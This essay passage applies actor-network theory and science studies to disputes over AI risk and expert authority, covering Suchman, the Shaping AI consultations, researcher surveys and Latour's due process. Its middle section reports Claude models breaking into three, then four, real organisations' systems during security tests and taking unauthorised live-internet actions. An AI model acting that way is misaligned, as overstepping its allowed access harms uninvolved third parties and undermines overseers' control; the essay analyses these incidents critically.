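Using actor-network theory, one author concluded that machines cannot escape us, while others concluded that chatbots already seek power over us. The theory's method is to trace the network, but researchers' conclusions depend heavily on what they include in it.

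### Suchman's objection

In *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI* (2023), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman questions the assumption, shared by most parties to these disputes, that "AI" names one thing. She argues that people quarrel over what AI does without asking how it came to count as a single object, and that critics who join the quarrel on these terms help to preserve the idea that it is one. In a passage that the blogger Stephen Downes quotes, she describes a "strategic vagueness" that benefits AI's promoters, because people who are unsure what the term refers to assume that others know. Her use of "thing" is nearly the opposite of Latour's, since he used the word for a gathering and she uses it for what people see once they have lost sight of the gathering. The linguist Emily Bender similarly denies, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the term refers to a coherent set of technologies.

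Suchman's objection works well against a prediction that AI will disempower humanity by 2100, if the prediction doesn't specify which system would do so, who would own it or how it would happen. The objection has less force against a claim about one named model in one test. It is also not enough to dismiss worries about general-purpose systems, because if the same model can write letters, write software and break into computers, the technology itself is broad, as well as the label "AI".

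### What British experts were arguing about

Researchers in Shaping AI, a project covering the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Canada, mapped disputes about AI between 2012 and 2022. In autumn 2021 the British team, at the University of Warwick, asked UK-based experts on AI and society to name the most important controversies of the previous ten years, including any overlooked ones. Respondents named facial recognition most often, and corporate research culture, data and machine bias were also prominent. According to Shaping AI's *Shifting AI controversies* (2023), many answers concerned how companies build and finance AI, not only how others use it. Respondents complained of data taken without consent, exploited workers and corporate control over research. They were also worried about GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, a year before ChatGPT came out.

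The team then selected five disputes for which respondents had suggested a comparatively large number of publications:

- COMPAS is software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that it was racially biased.
- The AI company DeepMind obtained patient data from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), which Powles and Hodson criticised in a 2017 paper.
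- Wang and Kosinski claimed in 2017 that neural networks could detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces more accurately than people could.
- Bender and her co-authors set out the dangers of large language models in a paper known as "Stochastic Parrots".
- Researchers and companies disagreed about whether deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could lead to AGI.

The team recorded who took part in each dispute on Twitter, how many replies a post drew and how long the reply chains became. The conversations about COMPAS were the broadest, and those about language models were the deepest. Activists and people from the tech industry were especially prominent overall. Policymakers, lawyers and medical professionals were prominent only in the DeepMind dispute.

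In March 2023 about 35 people who had answered the consultation met in London to assess the state of the five disputes. They came from universities, government, industry, campaign groups and the arts, and their organisations included Amnesty, the government's Office for AI and AstraZeneca. *The Shape-Shifter* (Gobbo, Marres and colleagues, 2026) describes how groups of five to seven each rated one dispute on five scales by cutting strips of cardboard to length, writing their reasons on them and stacking them on a nail. Each group then cut thicker strips for the ratings it agreed on. The organisers deliberately defined the scales loosely, and several groups gave two answers at once.

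| Dispute | How serious | Who took part | Local or global | Who has power | How hard to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Major | Experts and policymakers | Local | Few | Easy and hard |
| DeepMind and the NHS | Minor and major | Experts and publics | Local | Relatively few | Easy and hard |
| Sexual orientation from faces | Major | Experts and everybody | Both | Few | Hard |
| Deep learning and AGI | Minor and major | Experts | Both | Few | Easy |
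| Large language models | Major | Experts | Both | Few | Hard |

The reasons for the double answers are more informative than the ratings. In the DeepMind case, the parties had not followed existing standards for sharing data, which is fairly easy to fix, but the case also exposed a wider pattern of companies profiting from public data, which is harder to change. The COMPAS group saw the software as a visible part of a much larger problem of inequality in the United States, although a technician might try to fix its bias with a better-fitted model or more data. The language-model group thought its dispute would be hard to solve because a few companies control both the research and its use.

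All five groups found that power was concentrated in a few hands. Their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent findings, because the groups came from one pool of respondents and worked from dossiers by the same team. Some participants resisted the exercise. One said machine learning had too many dimensions for a handful of scales, and the COMPAS group compared its stack of cardboard to a statue and toppled it.

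Human extinction is not among the five disputes. The one about AGI comes closest, but it concerns whether deep learning can achieve AGI, not what would happen afterwards. The omission does not show that British experts thought extinction unlikely. The team asked specialists in AI and society about the past ten years, then picked disputes that had produced plenty of publications, a method less likely to pick up a danger that lies mostly in the future.

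### From deep disputes to wide ones

In *A tale of two controversies*, Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026) analyse the answers they collected from all four countries between 2021 and 2023. They contrast "AI frictions" with disputes about generative AI. Frictions are problems with a particular application in a particular setting, such as image recognition in a workplace, and they stay closely connected to specific topics. Disputes about generative AI touch on a great many topics, but only thinly. Over the period, frictions declined and disputes about generative AI rose, which the researchers describe as a shift from deep to wide controversies.

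In the Twitter study, "deep" referred instead to long chains of replies, and the language-model dispute was the deepest of the five. The two results are compatible, since people can argue at great length about an issue that touches many subjects only slightly.

Poletti and colleagues think deep disputes have more potential for democratic control. When a system causes trouble in a school or a court, organised groups can show they have a stake, and they know whom to hold to account. A wide dispute involves the general public, which has no obvious representative, and the dispute over extinction is about as wide as a dispute can be. This makes the risk hard to govern, but it is not evidence of how large the risk is. A government that acted only on deep disputes would have to wait until somebody had been hurt.

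The choice of respondents affects this result too. Engineers who work on the safety of the largest models would probably have named other disputes. The British experts answered in autumn 2021, but the consultation as a whole continued into 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared, so some of the apparent change over time may be a difference between national panels.

Researchers disagree about what such maps record. A 2024 article by Marres and colleagues on the British consultation calls AI a "super-controversy". It is listed in Human-IST's *Big Data & Society* (2025), which announces a special issue on AI controversies. A preprint, *Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism*, argues that public engagement with AI is less a dispute about technology than displaced political antagonism. If that is right, a researcher could map every position on AI without identifying the political conflict behind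 them.

### Four intrusions, described three ways

A recent case can illustrate what the third view adds, but the comparison is not a finding of any of the researchers above.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and entered the real systems of three organisations. Moyo (2026) reports in *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI admitted to a similar incident. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the first review had missed it and that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

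Someone who treats AI risk as a fact might say that the models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what their developers want. Anthropic also judged the behaviour misaligned in its September assessment. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, although the company found no attempt at concealment. But calling the models misaligned leaves out much of the explanation, including that the testers had told them they were in a simulation.

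The intrusions cannot be dismissed as hype, though Anthropic may well want people to know how capable its models are. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) reports that harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems before it was removed. The company's first account also did little to promote its models, since it mainly blamed the test environment, according to *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026).

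A description in Latour's style would include at least the following:

- **The models.** The first three cases involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. All ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models, which is standard in tests of this type.
- **The instructions.** The models had been given a false picture of their situation, since the testers believed, wrongly, that there was no internet access.
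- **The misconfiguration.** An error in the setup had left the connection open.
- **The testers.** Anthropic ran the exercises with an outside partner, Irregular. The incidents dated back to April, but Anthropic disclosed them only at the end of July.
- **The outside organisations.** They had no part in the tests and bore the consequences.
- **The company's assessment.** noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* argues that the September document contradicts the July explanation. The change may be mostly one of emphasis, because Anthropic had already conceded in July that Claude's actions "fall short of ideal behavior".

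This list is useful for prevention because the intrusions required several of these things at once. The same recklessness would have harmed nobody outside the test if the connection had been closed, and the open connection would have been a minor fault if the models had stopped when their surroundings looked real. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, calls the misconfiguration the root cause, but that choice depends on what one regards as normal. Anyone who expects models to be reckless will blame the connection, while anyone who expects setup errors will blame the model. Testers can address both by checking the connection before each run, reviewing transcripts promptly, and no longer relying on telling a model that nothing around it is real.

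Fixing the connection would not be enough, as a separate case shows. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Venturini's advice to follow the network also helps in interpreting the numbers, although advertisers played no part in these incidents. Four cases in 481 million transcripts seems negligible, while four in 141,000 is about one in 35,000. The rate at which Claude enters real systems when it has the chance should be calculated from only the runs in which it had an open connection. The searches may have included many runs without one, so neither figure gives that rate.

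The list is not enough to judge how worrying the models' behaviour was. If a model mistook the real world for a test, it needs better ways of telling the two apart, but if it would have carried on anyway, it has a more serious fault that might reappear where it could do more harm. Distinguishing these cases takes experiments that vary what the model is told and what it can observe. The list is also not enough to determine how far four intrusions should change anyone's estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe.

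Most of the listed items come from Anthropic, which built the models, searched the transcripts and judged the behaviour. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

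## Who has the authority to say how dangerous AI is

Anyone who relies on Anthropic's account of the four intrusions has to decide how far to trust the company's experts. Someone who treats AI risk as a fact will, like Price, defer to the experts with the best evidence. Someone who treats it as a projection will also want to explain the experts' standing. In the third view, experts are part of the gathering. They know things that nobody else knows, but that doesn't entitle them to decide alone what matters or who else may speak.

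### From one sentence to a Commission speech

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organisation, published a 22-word statement saying that preventing human extinction by AI should be "a global priority", on a level with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Philosophers, economists, legal scholars and physicists signed too.

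The statement gives no probability, evidence or date, which probably made it easier for so many different people to sign. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble explained that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to open up discussion. Two dangers can deserve the same priority without being equally likely, so the press release's headline went further than the statement when it put the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War".

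Fifteen weeks later, in her *2023 State of the Union Address*, von der Leyen (2023) read the whole sentence to the European Parliament and credited it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts. She said the window for guiding the technology was narrowing, and she proposed a global panel on AI, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), that would include scientists, tech companies and independent experts. But nothing she announced was specific to extinction. She wanted the AI Act adopted quickly and companies to follow its principles voluntarily until then. She also offered AI start-ups the use of European supercomputers to train their models, which if anything would speed up AI development. Her speech made the warning an official reason for urgency, but the policies would have made sense without it.

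In October 2024 Bengio became chair of a working group for the European Commission's code of practice on general-purpose AI, which gives companies guidance on complying with the AI Act. Bareis and colleagues cite the speech and the appointment as evidence that the story of catastrophic AI is already locking in political decisions. They don't show that the statement led to the appointment, and the Commission might have chosen Bengio anyway because of his eminence. Still, 17 months after signing an appeal to governments, he was helping the Commission write guidance, and neither the speech nor the appointment had required anyone to examine the claim about extinction.

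### What AI researchers worry about

The signatories chose themselves, so the statement cannot show what the whole field thinks. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed the field more broadly in June and July 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They collected 43,325 AI papers from a preprint site, identified 165,226 authors and emailed a random 99,516 of them. The final data covers 4,260 people, or 4.3 percent of those invited. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent is higher because it counts everyone who started the survey. Of the 4,260, 77 percent worked in universities or research organisations.

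One survey question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk got 3.4 percent, or about 126 people. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the survey's main coder, calls this a clear corrective to media hype. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern people instead of speculating about future ones.

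The 3.4 percent figure cannot support that conclusion, because it does not measure how many researchers think the risk is real. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could still worry most about fraud. Similarly, only 1.3 percent named environmental harm and 0.2 percent geopolitics, but this does not mean the rest deny that data centres use electricity or that governments compete over AI.

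The result also depends on how the team defined its categories. "Alignment and control", the worry that AI will not do what people want, was a separate category with 4.0 percent. Smaller categories covered advanced AI, human disempowerment and unspecified safety fears, including an answer that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety". Together with existential risk, these categories come to at most 12 percent, which is more than any single category in the survey. But merging can also favour the other side, since nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Karanam concedes that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story".

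A differently worded question gives a very different impression. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of those who answered put it at 10 percent or more. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treats researchers as if they could see the future, and that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. These objections are fair, but the same people could have given both sets of answers.

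Other results from the 2024 survey show more about how alarmed researchers were. About 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. These answers make it unlikely that most researchers expected doom, but they are compatible with a belief in a small chance of it. About half agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 5 percent of that group named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. So part of the dispute over danger is about what kind of AI will be built. The survey also predates the models that broke into real systems in 2026.

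O'Donovan and colleagues are inconsistent about expertise. They reject the idea that researchers have special access to the truth about AI's future, yet they use a count of researchers' worries to advise policymakers on which risks to put first. If one researcher's forecast deserves no special trust, they need some other reason to rely on a count of many researchers' worries.

### One expert's 10 percent

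In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the risk of extinction within a decade. He also judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*.

Hubinger's figure is the chance of an event, while the survey's 3.4 percent is the share of researchers who named extinction as their greatest worry, so the two don't conflict. Every researcher surveyed could agree with him and that share could still be 3.4 percent.

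Hubinger's two judgements are also consistent. A 10 percent risk over ten years would be about 1 percent a year if it were constant, but if today's models pose little danger, most of the risk must come from models that nobody has built yet. His estimate therefore depends on how capable those models will be, how well the methods for controlling them will work, and how companies and governments will behave. His work gives him unusually good evidence about control methods, but he has no more expertise on how governments will behave than any other well-informed citizen.

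Statisticians call such a number a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes something. No trials are possible, so the best available test is probably the forecaster's record on questions that do get answered, such as which dangerous skills the next model will have. If Hubinger's figure were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be about one in 10,000, a thousand times Price's crude upper limit. Someone who accepts Price's principle can therefore take the estimate seriously enough to investigate the risk, without having much confidence in it or treating 10 percent as a finding.

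O'Donovan and colleagues cite work by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie that predicts people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed. If that holds for AI, the most useful answer to ask an insider for is a range, with the reasons for it, rather than a single figure.

### Experts and everyone else

People outside the expert community can do little with a signed statement except believe it or not. In their introduction to the special issue announced by Human-IST, Marres and colleagues (2025) argue that controversies over AI can limit participation as well as widen it, and often reinforce the ranking of experts above lay people. The 2023 warning fits this description, since experts raised the alarm and von der Leyen responded by proposing a panel of experts and companies. The Shaping AI researchers also directed their consultations to experts, though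 they defined the group broadly.

Inviting more people may not produce the discussion that STS researchers hope for. The preprint *Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism* analyses 1,148,092 comments on 4,244 YouTube news videos from the French broadcaster TF1, posted between March 2022 and May 2024. It compares AI with electric vehicles, nuclear technologies and climate change, and finds little sign that a public had formed around AI as an issue. A closer reading found hostility aimed mostly at elites and institutions. The preprint explains this with the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea that people with unrelated grievances can unite against a common adversary, so the commenters don't need to agree about AI or even be very interested in it.

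Comments under television news are especially likely to express anger at elites, and patients discussing a diagnostic tool might sound different. But if the pattern is common, another warning from eminent scientists will not persuade these commenters, because they object partly to eminence itself. The pattern is also a problem for Latour, who expected people to gather around the thing in dispute.

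### Latour's four steps

In *Politics of Nature* (English translation 2004), Latour proposed a procedure to replace the division of labour in which experts establish the facts and everyone else then discusses values. He thought this division lets experts end an argument by appealing to nature, and brings values in too late, when a technology is already in use.

He replaced facts and values with four requirements. In the summary transcribed in Philobiblon's *Notes from Bruno Latour Politics and Nature*, perplexity and consultation make up the "power to take into account", while hierarchy and institution make up the "power to put in order". Perplexity and institution come from the old notion of a fact, which begins as a surprise and ends as something settled. Consultation and hierarchy come from the old notion of values. Applied to the claim that a future AI model could escape its makers' control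 and do irreversible harm, they would work roughly as follows:

1. Perplexity forbids anyone to rule the claim out in advance. Critics could not dismiss it as science fiction, and companies could not keep strange test results to themselves because they seemed minor.
2. Consultation requires a search for everyone with something to say about the claim. This would include security engineers, hospital managers who would have to cope if an AI system were switched off, the organisations that Claude broke into, and people in countries with no AI company. Latour gives ethicists the job of pointing out who is missing.
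3. Hierarchy means ranking the claim against what people already accept or want. Latour's example is the car, which society keeps although it kills some 8,000 people a year. With AI, people would have to weigh the danger against the medicines that a delay might postpone, and against harms such as discrimination that also need attention.
4. Institution means closing the discussion. If the claim survives, regulators and engineers can build on it without arguing it out again, for example by fixing a test result at which a company must stop training.

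Latour adds a "power to follow up", under which people watch what happens and can reopen the question. His *due process* requires that everyone who bears on a claim, or is affected by it, get a hearing before anyone treats it as settled. The 2023 statement reached the Commission without most of this process. Von der Leyen's panel would have met after the warning was official, and she mentioned no seat for people who neither study AI nor sell it. But the Nature editorial that told readers to stop talking about doomsday also fails due process, at the first step.

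Experts keep much of their authority in this scheme, because somebody has to run the tests and judge whether a result is solid. They lose the right to decide, from their findings alone, what everyone else must do. The extinction statement's claim that the risk "should be a global priority" is a claim about hierarchy. A computer scientist's signature is evidence that the danger deserves study, but it carries no special weight in deciding how the danger should rank against poverty or disease.

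### Where consultation should stop

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) accepted that their field, science and technology studies, had been right to open technical decisions to people other than certified scientists. This solved what they called the problem of legitimacy. But they argued that the field had no way to decide how far to widen participation, which they called the *problem of extension*. They warned that consulting as widely as possible risks paralysis, while relying on experts alone invites popular opposition.

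Collins and Evans argue that technical questions belong to people with relevant specialist experience, whether or not they have a certificate. They cite Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, who after the Chernobyl accident knew things about local grazing that government scientists had overlooked. Others called such people "lay experts", but Collins and Evans reject that phrase as a contradiction and call the farmers experts. In their view, someone in London who ate lamb had a vote but no standing on the technical question of how sheep take up radioactive caesium. A later paper in the same programme, *Expertise revisited II*, is stricter about "interactional expertise", the ability to talk competently about a field without practising it. It argues that this ability is only rarely relevant when citizens want to intervene in the technical phase of a public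 decision.

The rule has awkward results for the extinction debate. A network engineer with no degree who has cleaned up after an AI intrusion has standing on intrusions, but a Turing Award for work on neural networks does not make anyone an expert on whether a power grid could run without staff. Since nobody has experience of human extinction, the extinction claim has to be divided into parts with different experts for each. Hubinger's estimate covers all the parts, so no single person could have the expertise it requires.

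Collins and Evans also point out that politicians have to decide before scientists agree. Wide consultation makes the wait longer, which suits anyone who profits from delay. Luntz only needed the public to think that the debate was unfinished. Under Latour's second step, a company that wanted to avoid regulation could keep finding people who had not yet been heard. Latour insists on closure, but he writes that the state that would oversee the follow-up "remains to be invented", and in his summary he does not name anyone who could declare the hearing over. The rule Collins and Evans propose handles this better, though not completely. It would exclude hired publicists but not hired scientists such as those who worked for the tobacco companies.

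The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because Collins and Evans separate expertise from political rights. They later described their theory as an argument against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts. People who know how to test models should judge whether a model hides its intentions from testers, and a large assembly would add little. But everyone should have a say in how much risk to accept in exchange for faster medical research. The main conflict is over who chooses what to test. A laboratory that looks for signs of takeover but not for discrimination has already decided which harm matters more, and Latour has the better case here for letting outsiders in.

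### When the experts work for the makers

Neither proposal deals well with the fact that the people who know the most about the strongest AI models work for the companies that make them. Collins and Evans explicitly set aside the question of whether scientists are trustworthy to ask what their knowledge is worth. With AI, the two questions are hard to separate. Latour's consultation has the same problem, because an assembly can discuss only what the companies have disclosed.

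The evidence about expert opinion has this weakness too. Most respondents to the 2024 survey worked outside companies, and many had probably never examined an unreleased model. Respondents at companies were more likely to say the public worries too much about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues expect researchers' views to become harder to obtain as companies, which have reasons for secrecy, take over more of the field. Hubinger is worth listening to because he presumably sees much that university researchers don't, but he works for a company with a product to sell, so there is also reason to want a second opinion.

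On 8 October 2026, Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. People who leave no longer depend on the employer whose products they judge, but they lose access to its unreleased models, and their knowledge quickly goes out of date. If the most worried employees leave, less worried ones will run the safety tests. Bengio's advice would be easier to follow if former staff had more places outside the companies where they could still examine the models.

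A law that Illinois adopted in July 2026 might let auditors see inside AI companies without being their employees. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028. They will work only if auditors can examine the relevant models and don't lose business by reporting bad news. Auditors will also need people who understand these systems, many of whom now work for the companies or hold their shares.

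Audits could establish whether a company ran the tests it said it ran and whether the results match what it published, but they will not settle whether Hubinger's 10 percent is right. Outsiders could trust such findings much more than anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction. By Collins and Evans's rule, qualified auditors should do the checking, while Latour would want the people at risk to have a say in what the auditors check. Until 2028, outsiders in Illinois and elsewhere will depend mostly on what companies choose to disclose and on investigations the companies agree to, such as METR's at Anthropic.
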